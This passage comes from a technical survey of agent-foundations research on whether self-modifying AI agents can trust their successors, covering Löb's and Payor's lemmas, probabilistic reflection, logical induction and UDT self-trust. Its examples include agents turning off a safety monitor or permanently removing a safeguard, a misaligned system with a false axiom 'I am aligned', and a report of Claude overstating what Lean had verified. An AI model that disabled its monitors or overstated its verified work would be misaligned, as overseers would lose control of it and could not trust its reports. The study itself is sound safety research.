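| Bot 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Bot 3 | yes | no | no |

Payor also argues that Bot 2 accepts every successor that Bot 1 accepts. His argument requires that whenever a program accepts a successor, the theory can prove that the program accepts it. Any program that halts with an answer meets this condition, because the steps of its computation can be written as a proof in the theory.

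Bot 2 rejects Bot 3, even though Bot 3 is a reasonable successor. If the theory is sound, □□G⁺(Y) is true exactly when □G⁺(Y) is, so Bot 3 accepts the same programs as Bot 2. But to approve Bot 3, Bot 2 has to prove □□G⁺(Y) → □G⁺(Y) for every Y. If Y always refuses chocolate, this becomes □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this conditional also proves □⊥, the statement that the theory itself is inconsistent, and a sound theory can't prove that statement.

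Payor concludes that his repair doesn't give Bot 2 any general ability to trust its own theory. The repair works because Bot 2 looks for a proof immediately before accepting a successor, so he could add a box at that point. He suspects that the original design fails because a proof of some fixed length has to establish that all future proofs, of any length, are correct. He thinks it is safer to show that a justification will exist whenever the agent needs one, but he offers this as a working theory and admits that he has no crisp explanation for it. He also thinks that trust in proofs up to some length would be enough for Bot 3. A theory can in principle prove that its proofs within a given limit are correct by checking each one, but the number of proofs grows very quickly with the limit.

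### Goals that a successor can put off

Every program in the chain has to accept chocolate. The same repair fails if the goal is for *some* program in the chain to act, for example by pressing a button. By analogy with G⁺, let P(X) mean that X presses the button or hands over to a successor Y with □P(Y). Consider a program that hands over to a copy of itself if it can prove that it satisfies P, and otherwise presses the button. If it has no such proof, it presses the button and so satisfies P. If it has one, it hands over to a copy that provably satisfies P, so it again satisfies P. This argument can be carried out in the theory, so the theory proves that the program satisfies P. The program therefore hands over to its copy, which does the same, and no program ever presses the button.

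Researchers in agent foundations call this the procrastination paradox. Even if the theory is sound, P fails to express the goal because an endless chain of promises satisfies P.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a related failure in an agent that acts if an action is safe *or* if it can prove that the action meets this same condition. Every action then meets the condition, for the same reason that A ↔ (q ∨ □A) makes A provable whether or not q is true. G⁺ avoids this because it joins the two parts with "and", so each program has to accept chocolate itself, whatever its successors do. Payor's repair is therefore safe for goals of this form, such as "never leak user data", but not for goals such as "eventually report the fault".

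### Changing the theory

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory if the agent's own theory has an axiom stating that the weaker theory's proofs are correct. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ add to Tₙ the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈, and so on. The tenth successor uses Peano arithmetic and can't approve another this way. Starting with a theory stronger than every Tₙ doesn't help much, because the first successor has to use some particular Tₙ, which allows only n more handovers.

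Each successor can also prove fewer mathematical theorems than the last. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new branches after every cut, and the player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic proves this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. T₁ proves it for all heights, so an agent that hands over from T₁ to T₀ loses that theorem.

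One could try to avoid the countdown with an endless chain of theories, each with an axiom that the next theory's proofs are correct. In the simplest version, the theories differ only in their numbers in the chain. The first theory can therefore prove that any of its own proofs becomes a proof in the second if we add one to every theory's number. Since it has the axiom that the second theory's proofs are correct, it can prove that its own are correct too, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

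Yudkowsky and Herreshoff block this argument by adding a condition to the axiom. The nth theory may rely on the next one only if n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. The first theory can check this condition for any particular n, but it can't prove that the condition holds for all n, so it can no longer convert all its proofs at once. If ZF is consistent, so is every theory in the chain, and the agents can go on approving successors forever. However, the first theory proves that the condition fails for some n, and therefore that ZF is inconsistent. The agent has avoided the obstacle by adopting an unsound theory, which might also prove that a harmful action is safe.

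**Parametric polymorphism.** Another of their constructions adds a constant κ to the theory. κ stands for a whole number, but the theory has almost no information about which one. The new axiom is

> If κ > 0 and this theory proves p, then p is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Suppose the child acts only when it proves that its action is safe for κ steps. The parent can then conclude that the child's action is safe for κ − 1 steps. If the parent has already used one step, this meets its own standard of κ steps, so the parent can approve a child that uses the same theory.

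We can prove the theory consistent by induction on κ. If κ is 0, the axiom is true because its condition is false. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, then everything the theory proves is also true when κ is n, which is what the axiom requires when κ is n + 1. So the axioms are true however large κ is.

The agent gives up open-ended goals, since its guarantees cover only κ steps. It also can't prove that κ is greater than 0, because the axioms also hold when κ is 0. We can see from outside that κ could be a trillion, but κ doesn't correspond to anything in the agent's world. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present the approach as a sign that the obstacle isn't absolute, rather than as a theory for a real agent.

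The logician Dan Willard constructed consistent theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency. They are too weak for Gödel's theorem to apply. Willard takes subtraction and division as basic instead of addition and multiplication, and the theories can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Without that fact, the usual construction of self-referential sentences fails.

An agent with such a theory could prove □⊥ → ⊥. But Bot 1 needs □G(Y) → G(Y) for every Y, and a consistent theory can still prove that a bad successor is good. The agent would also struggle to prove much about software, since ordinary reasoning about programs assumes that multiplication always gives an answer.

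Whether an agent can approve its successors also depends on its environment. Earlier work proved that certain agents can approve similar successors in environments where they can prove that some basic properties hold. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) builds on this result by showing that causal graphs with a particular structure are one such environment.

### Checking proofs one at a time

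The theory doesn't need any change if the parent waits to see the child's proofs. Let t be a particular sequence of formulas. Peano arithmetic can prove

> if t is a proof of p, then p.

For any specific t, Peano arithmetic can prove the statement "if t is a proof of p, then p". Either t is a proof of p, in which case Peano arithmetic proves p, or it isn't, in which case Peano arithmetic can verify this by inspecting t. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, calls this statement *explicit reflection*, and Gödel suggested in 1938 that it was provable. The formula □p → p differs because it covers every t at once, and Löb's theorem applies only to this general version.

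The child can therefore attach a proof to each action it proposes, and the parent can check the proof before allowing the action. The child may still be far more capable than the parent, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But the parent has to keep running, since it no longer approves the child in advance, and it needs some way to stop the child from acting without permission. The parent also faces the original problem again if it is to replace the part of itself that checks proofs.

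### Artemov's consistency proof

Artemov claims much more than this. According to him, Peano arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense that the mathematician David Hilbert originally had in mind, so for nearly a century logicians have drawn the wrong lesson from Gödel's theorem. He doesn't dispute the theorem itself, which shows that Peano arithmetic can't prove the single sentence

> for every x, x is not a proof of 0 = 1.

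He argues that this sentence is stronger than consistency. Peano arithmetic has non-standard models, which contain additional "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these models, one of the additional numbers satisfies the formula for "is a proof of 0 = 1", although it doesn't encode any real proof. Hilbert was concerned only with real, finite proofs. Artemov therefore represents consistency by an infinite list of sentences:

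> 0 is not a proof of 0 = 1; 1 is not a proof of 0 = 1; 2 is not a proof of 0 = 1; …

Peano arithmetic proves each sentence on this list. To prove the list as a whole, Artemov uses a *selector proof*, which has two parts. The selector is a computable function that takes a number n and produces a proof of the nth sentence. The verifier is one ordinary proof that the selector always succeeds.

Peano arithmetic can't define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. Given a proof d, his selector finds the most complex formula in d and uses the definition of truth for that formula's level. It then shows that every axiom in d is true under this definition and that the rules of inference preserve truth. Since 0 = 1 is not true, d can't be a proof of it. The selector computes this argument from d, and Peano arithmetic can prove that the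 computation always gives a correct proof.

Peano arithmetic thus proves that each sentence on the list *has a proof*. It still can't prove that all the sentences are true, because that would again require □p → p. Likewise, in the hydra game, Peano arithmetic can prove that each height has a proof, but it can't prove the theorem for all heights. Artemov cites a lemma by E. Gadsby that explains the difference. If the selector's proofs all used some fixed finite set of axioms, Peano arithmetic could prove the single general sentence. But Artemov's selector needs more axioms for more complex proofs. On his account, Gödel's theorem rules out only consistency proofs that use a fixed finite set of axioms.

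His method also has limits. Peano arithmetic has no selector proof that Peano arithmetic plus Gödel's consistency sentence is consistent, and none for any stronger theory.

Logicians can accept all of this mathematics and still disagree about whether the infinite list is what "consistent" means. An agent deciding whether to approve a successor doesn't need to settle that question, since Artemov emphasises that selector proofs add no new theorems to Peano arithmetic. An agent that has verified its consistency in his sense can prove exactly what it could before, so Bot 1 still rejects its copy.

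Gödel's single sentence would have been much more useful. Let A be the claim that a program never breaks some rule that a computer can check. If A is false, Peano arithmetic can prove ¬A by verifying a particular violation. If Peano arithmetic is consistent and proves A, it can't also prove ¬A, so A is true. An agent that could prove Gödel's sentence could therefore trust its proofs of every claim of this form.

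The agent might instead change its rule for acting and accept a successor when it has a selector proof that each of the successor's possible proofs would be correct. Artemov doesn't discuss successors, but this is close to Payor's idea of proving that a justification will exist when the agent needs one. However, such selector proofs are too easy to find. For any sentence p and number x, the selector has to prove "if x is a proof of p, then p". If x is a proof of p, the selector uses that proof to derive the conditional. If x isn't a proof of p, the selector outputs the calculation that shows this, and the conditional again follows. Peano arithmetic can prove that this works for every x, whatever p is.

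Artemov describes a selector of this kind for consistency and rejects it as a trick. He requires a selector to come from an argument that also makes sense as ordinary mathematics. Human readers can apply this requirement, but he concedes that formal syntax alone can't distinguish the two kinds of selector, so an agent that searches for formal proofs would accept both. Its new rule would approve any successor that acts on proofs of safety in the agent's own theory, without testing whether that theory is sound. A misaligned system with the false axiom "I am aligned" in addition to Peano arithmetic would have a selector proof that its proofs of its own alignment are correct. Even Artemov's better selector would work for this system, because the enlarged theory is consistent.

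Artemov concludes that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI, and that the remaining problems are engineering, alignment and formal verification. He is right about proofs that an agent already has, for which explicit reflection is enough. But the Löbian obstacle remains, because it concerns proofs that a successor will find later.

### Is there an obstacle at all?

In an online exchange with Demski, one critic argued that the obstacle rests on a mistake. The symbols of a logic have no meaning until somebody interprets them, and whether the logic is sound depends on the interpretation. For example, a chess program whose rules omit castling can reason flawlessly from those rules and still be wrong about the game. No proof inside the logic can rule out this kind of error, with or without Löb's theorem. Every agent that acts on its reasoning must therefore already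 assume that its logic fits the world. On the critic's view, this assumption stays outside the logic, where the agent tests it against experience and revises it when it fails. An agent that makes this assumption can accept a proof from any source, including a successor.

Demski corrected the critic's view that turning the assumption into an axiom would automatically make the logic inconsistent. Adding an axiom that the *old* logic is sound is safe if that logic is sound, but adding an axiom that the *enlarged* logic is sound nearly always makes it inconsistent. The obstacle remains even with the safe axiom, because an agent with the enlarged logic can approve successors that use the old logic but not successors that use the enlarged one.

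Demski asked what the agent does with the assumption if it stays outside the logic. The critic had said that the agent's reasoning doesn't change. Demski answered that it is then the same agent Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described, and it still rejects its copy.

To explain the disagreement, Demski separated the logic an agent *reasons with* from the logic it *endorses*. An agent reasons with a logic if that logic's theorems guide its actions. It endorses a logic if it would explicitly accept that everything the logic proves is true. An agent can reason with a logic without endorsing it, much as people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. If □p means that p is a theorem of the logic the agent reasons with, then endorsing that logic would mean proving □p → p for every p. By Löb's theorem, a consistent agent can't do this, so the logics it endorses are weaker than the one it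 reasons with. Demski says that trusting another agent requires endorsing the logic that agent reasons with, so an agent can't trust a copy of itself.

A system might act on every proof of safety it finds and yet fail to prove that its proofs of safety are correct. Even a sound system would lack such a proof, so its absence isn't a sign of doubt.

The critic replied that a definition of trust must be bad if it prevents an agent from trusting itself. In the critic's view, it should be enough for the parent to reason with a logic that the child endorses, and to accept only the child's proofs in that logic. Whether the child then *acts* on those proofs is a separate problem. Demski, however, defines trusting an agent as being willing to rely on it for critical tasks. A child that may use only the weaker logic is less capable than its parent. If the parent is also limited to the weaker logic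 when it decides what to do, the original obstacle returns because the parent can't prove that delegating is safe.

An agent can rely on its logic without proving that the logic is sound, because its code makes it act whenever it finds a proof. A designer could add an instruction to hand control to any program that acts on proofs of safety in the same theory. If the theory is sound, this is safe, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it. But the designer, rather than the agent, would have justified the handover. The agent couldn't judge a successor that the instruction doesn't cover, such as one with a better theory. If the agent could also rewrite its own instructions, it would have no general proof that the handover instruction is worth keeping.

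The critic still held that showing there is no problem counts as solving it, and promised a more formal account. Demski later returned to the discussion and conceded that he had been stubborn in insisting on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable. He noted that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had said only that Löb's theorem *seems* to present an obstacle, and asked whether the formal account had appeared. The exchange ends without the new agent design Demski had asked for.

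During the exchange, Demski also considered a more radical answer, in which logic is only a tool and some other process, such as reinforcement learning, decides when to rely on it. He thought this was legitimate but unsatisfying for anyone who wants to use logic to design the decision procedure. Demski and colleagues have since turned to agents that maximise expected utility, which don't need a proof before they act.

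## Replacing proof by degrees of belief

An agent that maximises expected utility can hand over to a successor because this will probably turn out well, without first proving that it will. A natural reading of the box for such an agent is threshold belief, where □p means that the agent gives p a probability of at least, say, 0.9. Löb's theorem fails on this reading, which removes the Löbian obstacle in its original form. But self-referential sentences still limit what the agent can know about its own probabilities, and the positive results about self-trust need strong assumptions.

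### Trust without belief

Models of probability closely resemble possible-worlds models. The main difference is that each world has a probability measure instead of a set of accessible worlds (Heifetz and Mongin, *The Modal Logic of Probability*).

Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.02 to A, the statement that it is aligned, and knows that it does. Then □A is false, and the system is certain that □A is false, so it is also certain of □A → A. It is therefore certain that if it believes A, A is true, even though it thinks it is almost certainly misaligned. The formula □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem when □ means provability, is false of this system.

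We can also put a contradiction in place of A. A system that knows the laws of probability knows that it gives ⊥ probability 0, so it is certain of ¬□⊥, "I do not believe a contradiction". A consistent theory that meets Löb's conditions cannot prove the corresponding statement, that it does not prove a contradiction. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong (2013) with the general observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski takes the equivalence of trust and belief in GL as a hint that Löb's theorem could not have carried over.

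Axiom K fails too, as the example of the ten requirements showed, and two beliefs are enough to make it fail. Let p be "the audit report is accurate" and q be "the system is aligned", and suppose the system considers three cases:

| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| The report is accurate and the system is aligned | 0.82 |
| The report is accurate and the system is misaligned | 0.09 |
| The report is inaccurate and the system is misaligned | 0.09 |

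The probability of p is 0.91. The conditional p → q is false only when p is true and q is false, so its probability is also 0.91. But q has a probability of only 0.82, so the system believes p and p → q without believing q. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (Demski, 2023) gives the general bound. If p and p → q each have a probability above c, it follows only that q has a probability above 2c − 1. A long argument for alignment can therefore have a very improbable conclusion even if the system believes every premise.

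In exchange, the system can believe that it is aligned and still allow that it might not be. If it gives A a probability of 0.95 and knows this, it believes A but gives a probability of 0.05 to "I believe that I am aligned, and I am not". A KD45 system has to rule that statement out.

### The limits of self-knowledge

Löb's proof uses K, but even without K the theorem would hold if the system always knew its own probabilities exactly. Suppose its theory proves that whenever the system gives a sentence probability at least 0.9, it is certain that it does. Suppose the theory also proves □A → A, and let ψ be the sentence from Löb's proof, with ψ ↔ (□ψ → A).

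1. If □ψ is true, the system gives ψ at least 0.9 and is certain of □ψ.
2. ψ and □ψ together imply A. Since one of the two is certain, no probability is lost, and the system gives A at least 0.9. So □A is true, and therefore A.
3. The theory has now proved □ψ → A, which is equivalent to ψ. The system is therefore certain of ψ, which makes □ψ true, and A follows.

If A is the contradiction ⊥, the theory can prove □⊥ → ⊥ from the laws of probability, so by this argument it proves ⊥. Exact self-knowledge about every sentence is therefore inconsistent. The 0.02 system avoids this problem because it only needs to know that its probability for A is well below 0.9.

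A single sentence is enough to show the problem. Consider again the agent that counts as aligned if it keeps its safety monitor on, and suppose it keeps the monitor on exactly when it thinks it probably won't:

> A ↔ P(A) < ½.

Demski calls a sentence A that is true exactly when P(A) < ½ a *probabilistic liar*. Suppose the agent knows the exact value of P(A). If the value is below ½, the agent is certain that P(A) < ½, so it is certain of A, and P(A) is 1. If the value is ½ or more, the agent is certain that A is false, and P(A) is 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the agent can't know the exact value.

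Philosophers have proposed different responses. In *Self-referential probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) considers the Dutch book argument that an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. She suggests that an agent should not bet according to its degrees of belief in this case. *How to express self-referential probability* restates the principle of self-knowledge using a truth predicate, so that if it is *true* that p has at least a certain probability, the agent is certain that this is true. This principle need not apply to paradoxical sentences on accounts where they are neither true nor false.

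### Knowing one's probabilities almost exactly

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász took another approach, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define its own truth. They weakened self-knowledge very slightly. Their *reflection principle* applies to every sentence p and all rational numbers a and b:

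> If a < P(p) < b, then P(a < P(p) < b) = 1.

The first P(p) is the probability the system actually gives p, and the last is part of a sentence in the system's own language about that probability. Under the principle, if the probability lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does. The system can therefore know its probabilities to a million decimal places, but the principle doesn't guarantee that it knows any of them exactly.

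This is enough to deal with the probabilistic liar. If P(A) were below ½, the system would be certain of that, and P(A) would be 1. If P(A) were above ½, the system would be certain of that too, and P(A) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(A) is exactly ½, and the principle does not apply at that boundary. The system is certain that P(A) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer pair of numbers around ½, but it assigns probability ½ to P(A) being below ½. As with Artemov's list of consistency statements, the system accepts every sentence on an infinite list without accepting the general statement that summarizes them.

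The construction has three limitations that matter for trust. First, the proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but doesn't give a way to compute them, and Demski and colleagues accept that the framework is not computationally feasible.

Second, certainty does not guarantee truth. In a comment on *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Demski considers a sentence L equivalent to P(L) < 1. If P(L) were below 1, reflection would make the system certain of that, and hence of L, which is a contradiction. So P(L) is 1, and L is false. An ideal reasoner of this kind is wrongly certain that it is not certain of L. Reliability, □L → L, fails here even though nobody has misled the system.

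Third, the reflection principle describes the system from outside. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* distinguishes this outer principle from an inner one that the system itself could believe. The system can satisfy the outer principle and be certain that its probabilities obey the usual laws, but it must give probability 0 to the claim that they both obey those laws and satisfy the inner principle. As before, an agent can reason with a logic that it can't endorse. Degrees of belief let it endorse much more than a theory can prove about itself, though not everything.

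### Trusting one's later judgement

Unlike real systems, the systems in the previous section also know every logical consequence of their beliefs. A program's code may determine whether it always satisfies its specification, even though working out the answer would take longer than the program will ever run. Demski and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "computational"; the older name is "logical uncertainty".

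*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about its own probabilities, and improves them over time. The algorithm resembles a betting market in which the probability of a sentence is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The traders are efficient programs that look for predictably wrong prices. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually publishes its results. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Any algorithm that meets this condition is a *logical inductor*.

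Logical induction replaces the Dutch book argument with a weaker test. The bookmaker in the usual argument knows all the logical consequences of the agent's beliefs, so an agent with limited computing power would inevitably lose. A logical inductor only has to avoid being easy to exploit, where ease depends on how complicated the betting strategy is to describe and compute.

The self-trust theorem is about how a logical inductor regards its own later probabilities. Let Pₙ be its probabilities on day n, and let m be a later day. Roughly,

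> Pₙ(A, given that Pₘ(A) > t) is at least t, with an error that vanishes as n grows.

If the inductor supposes that it will later assign A a probability above 0.9, its current probability for A under that supposition is about 0.9 or more. Otherwise a trader could keep buying underpriced tickets and selling them once the inductor had made its later judgement. If this worked infinitely often, the trader's profits would have no limit.

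The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition Pₘ(A) > t with a weight that rises from 0 to 1 as Pₘ(A) goes from t to slightly above t. The gradual weight is needed because of sentences like "on day m, I will give this sentence a probability below ½". If the inductor conditioned on its later probability being above ½, it would have to treat the sentence as false.

This kind of trust is more informative than □(□A → A), which the 0.02 system satisfied only because it did not believe A. Suppose two systems each give A a probability of 0.02 and expect new evidence next month. The first will get a careful auditor's report, and the second will get compliments from its users. The table counts cases out of 1,000 that each system considers equally likely.

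| | Auditor's report | Users' compliments |
|---|---|---|
| The system is aligned | 20 | 20 |
| It comes to believe A | 10 | 100 |
| It comes to believe A and is aligned | 9 | 18 |
| Probability of "if I come to believe A, then A" | 0.999 | 0.918 |
| Probability of A, given that it comes to believe A | 0.9 | 0.18 |

Both systems believe the conditional "if I come to believe A, then A", because each will probably not come to believe A. But the second system expects that if it does come to believe A, it will probably be wrong. The self-trust theorem is about the last row, so it shows how the system regards a belief it doesn't have yet, a question the KD45 version of trust left open.

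The theorem holds only in the limit and does not give a date after which the error is small. If we replaced the prices of the first million days with arbitrary numbers, the algorithm would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a limited number of days. As Demski and colleagues put it, the early beliefs can be almost anything, since the inductor has not yet had time to think. A developer deciding whether to let such a system rewrite itself on day 1,000 therefore can't use the theorem to judge how accurate the system's beliefs are on that day.

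Trusting one's later probabilities also does not settle what to do. *Seeking Collaborators* reports a limited tiling result for decisions based on logical induction, and contrasts this approach with an earlier one that used *reflective oracles*. These are imaginary devices that let agents assign probabilities to claims about themselves and similar agents by looking ahead to the output of any computation, including their own. They make trust easy because an agent can foresee everything its successor will do, which no real agent can.

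### Payor's lemma with probabilities

The failure of Löb's theorem is good news for an agent that wants to trust itself, but it also takes away the argument that made two FairBots cooperate. Payor's lemma is more robust. Demski shows that its proof works for threshold belief if the theory follows two rules:

- If the theory proves p, it proves that P(p) = 1.
- If the theory proves p → q, it proves that P(p) ≤ P(q).

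The first rule gives necessitation. The second means that a system that believes a sentence also believes any weaker one. Payor's proof uses K only once, to get from □A to □(□A → A). Since □A → A is weaker than A, it is at least as probable and meets the same threshold. In general, K lets the system combine two uncertain premises, and the conclusion can be less probable than either.

So if the monitoring agent keeps its monitor on whenever it assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to "if I believe that I will keep it on, I will", its theory proves that it will keep the monitor on. If the 0.02 system is misaligned, the lemma's assumption is false of it, as it was of the misaligned system whose beliefs we built in stages, so neither system is a counterexample.

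Demski was not sure whether the rules are consistent. By themselves they are, because giving every sentence probability 1 satisfies them, but that model is not useful. He also considered adding the rules that disprovable sentences have probability 0 and that P(p) + P(q) = P(p ∧ q) + P(p ∨ q). He left open whether the combined rules are consistent when the language contains probabilistic liar sentences.

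The 0.02 system can exist even in a language with self-referential sentences. We can show this by adapting the staged construction that we used for belief without axiom 4. There are two worlds, an aligned one with weight 0.02 and a misaligned one with weight 0.98. At stage 0, every sentence has probability 0. At each later stage, a sentence's probability is the total weight of the worlds where it was true at the previous stage. A therefore has probability 0.02 from stage 1, and the system is certain of this from stage 2. As in the earlier argument, everything the theory proves is true at both worlds from some stage onwards, so the theory never proves a contradiction.

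It is a poor model of sensible uncertainty because the probability of the liar sentence keeps jumping between 0 and 1. It would be better if the lemma held in the framework of Christiano and colleagues, where the liar sentence has probability ½.

Yudhister Kumar tried to prove this in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*. He assumed that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when the theory proves it. Demski objected that L is a counterexample, since it has probability 1 but is neither true nor provable. Kumar later wrote in a note that the framing of his post was "somewhat confused" and that readers should not take it literally, though he stands by some of the core intuitions.

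Replacing "the theory proves" with "the system is certain" throughout repairs the argument. A system can satisfy the reflection principle and be certain that its probabilities obey the usual laws. Suppose it does both. It is then certain that it gives □A → A at least as high a probability as A. Reflection replaces necessitation, because if p has probability 1, the system is certain that p has a probability above 0.9. The remaining steps still hold, so if the system is certain of □(□A → A) → A, it is certain of A. However, because of L, we can't infer that A is true from the system's certainty alone.

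Kumar applies the lemma to three agents with different thresholds for cooperating, say 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95. E stands for "everyone cooperates", and each agent cooperates if the probability it gives to □E → E exceeds its own threshold. The box uses the highest threshold, 0.95, so any probability above it is enough for all three agents.

Kumar introduces a separate set of probabilities for each agent, but his proof treats the agents as if they shared one. We can fix this by letting □p mean that *every* agent assigns p a probability above 0.95. This box still satisfies necessitation, and if p provably implies q, then □p implies □q, so the lemma applies and the agents cooperate.

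One commenter extended the result to unreliable agents, which probably, but not certainly, cooperate when their condition is met. If each cooperates with probability above 0.9, the probability that all three do is above 0.7. With thresholds chosen to match, the theory proves that E has a probability above 0.7. Demski replied that this conclusion is less closely connected to what the agents do. We should expect them to cooperate if their probability estimates are any good, whereas a proof of E in a sound theory would guarantee E.

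### Trust as having no wish to modify

The results so far are about an agent's beliefs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues study trust, which they define as a preference for leaving one's later self unmodified. They call their results mathematical sketches.

Their agents use *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. For example, suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10, but a UDT agent still pays, because it would have wanted to commit to paying before the toss. An agent whose decision theory leads it to refuse would wish it could bind its later self, and so does not trust that later self.

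UDT 1.1 chooses a whole *policy*, a plan with an action for every possible observation, while UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time. A self-modifying action fixes some later part of the policy, and we can compare a policy containing such an action with one that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 has one assumption, *policy fairness*, which means that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For every self-modifying policy, there is one that behaves the same way without self-modification and therefore has the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation, however, so it has no later decision-maker to trust. Demski and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, want a parent to trust a child whose choices it can't predict.

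The theorem for UDT 1.0 gets closer because the agent makes each choice separately, but this also makes coordination harder. Suppose an agent has to press a green or a red button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self has less than a one-third chance of pressing green, it does better to press red. It may then end up with $5 instead of $10, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself.

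The theorem therefore adds the assumption of *policy coordination*. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each action in that policy must also look at least as good to the agent as the action it actually takes. Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this result because it depends almost entirely on policy coordination. They write that the agent's self-trust comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". The theorem does not explain how an agent could arrive at that belief by thinking about how it makes decisions.

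### Faith in joint argmax

Their third theorem is meant to supply the explanation. Suppose an agent could bind itself in the morning to keeping the safety monitor on that afternoon. The argument that it gains nothing by doing so has five steps.

1. Locking in the decision is worth as much as leaving its code alone and then keeping the monitor on anyway. This is a more detailed fairness assumption. The theorem also assumes that a self-modification changes only one later choice and can't force another self-modification.
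2. That outcome is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary morning action and an afternoon action.
3. The agent expects at least as much if it knows the afternoon action only under the description "the one that belongs to the best combination". This is *faith in joint argmax*. ("Argmax" is the mathematical name for the option with the highest value.)
4. The agent is certain that its afternoon self, choosing separately, will pick the same action.
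5. The agent knows that its afternoon self chooses in this way, so it learns nothing by supposing it. Some ordinary morning action is therefore worth at least as much as locking in the decision.

The agent needs to know only how it will decide in the afternoon, not what it will do, which is an improvement on the second theorem. But the third step requires a great deal. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from keeping the monitor on and 8 from turning it off, but isn't sure how its own comparison will come out. It might then expect only 9 from "whatever my comparison favours". In that case Faith fails, and the agent expects to gain 1 by committing now to keeping the monitor on.

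Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They think it nearly violates the requirement that the agent be unable to predict its later choices. The proof also requires the agent to calculate expected values of its own expected values. The framework of Christiano and colleagues could give this calculation a meaning, but no real agent could run the framework.

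Logical induction is computable, but it does not fit easily with UDT. UDT judges every action by the agent's earliest beliefs, which are arbitrary for a logical inductor. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to act as if it had learned from its later thinking whenever that would help, but they don't yet know how to define "observation" for an agent that changes its beliefs by thinking.

### Learning in place of foresight

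*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned note written after September 2025, weakens faith in joint argmax by allowing the agent to underestimate its later choice by some amount ε. Because the original proof uses faith only once, the error does not grow in the remaining steps, and the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. In the example with the monitor, ε is 1.

The next question in the note is whether the agent can learn to reduce the error. The type of agent used here tests hypotheses of the form "this choice will earn at least so much" and drops those that fail. Under further assumptions, its *average* error over all rounds tends to zero. The same is true of the errors in the fourth and fifth steps, where the original theorem also assumed more than a bounded agent could know.

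A low average error doesn't rule out rare failures. If the agent misjudged its later self only on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it would do so 20 times in the first million rounds, and its average error would tend to zero. But it could permanently remove a safeguard in just one of those rounds. The note keeps the restriction that a self-modification changes only one later choice, and lists weakening it as an open problem. Demski and colleagues expect any realistic theorem about learning agents to need some restriction of this kind, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in a finite time.

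One assumption is that what the agent does in one situation carries no information about what it does in another. The note offers two ways to do without this assumption. The agent can settle for the best outcome among a limited class of situations, or it can commit to exploring, which means trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often but less and less frequently. For an agent with a safety monitor, exploring includes turning the monitor off. The proof also assumes that the environment keeps rewarding each combination in the same way, so it doesn't cover mistakes that can't be undone. The note shows no sign of outside review, and its long chain of lemmas would need checking before anyone relied on it.

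### From one agent to two

In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling because probabilistic results seem strong enough and the solutions they need look less suspicious. He thinks it is better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to have the system prove some safety condition for every action. He still expects arguments like Löb's to matter for cooperation, though ideally Payor's lemma would replace them.

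According to his project description at MATS, he has also made perfecting decision theory a lower priority, and wants to model something closer to what happens in AI companies. His current model has two logical inductors, one representing the scientific and philosophical progress of humans and the other the progress of AI. The question is when the first should trust the second.

*What comes with cheap math?* describes work on such a model, which adapts existing results about when to defer to someone else's probabilities. The author and a collaborator, Anson Berns, did most of the work in conversation with Claude Opus 4.8, and had Claude check its proofs in Lean. The author had not yet read the Lean proofs, or even the theorem statements, and questioning Claude had already exposed several large gaps between what it claimed and what Lean had verified. The post also notes that the setup unrealistically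 uses a naive decision theory instead of an updateless one and ignores self-fulfilling prophecies, so it doesn't cover an AI system whose alignment depends on what people or the system itself believe about it.

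## Judging whether a trained model meets the assumptions

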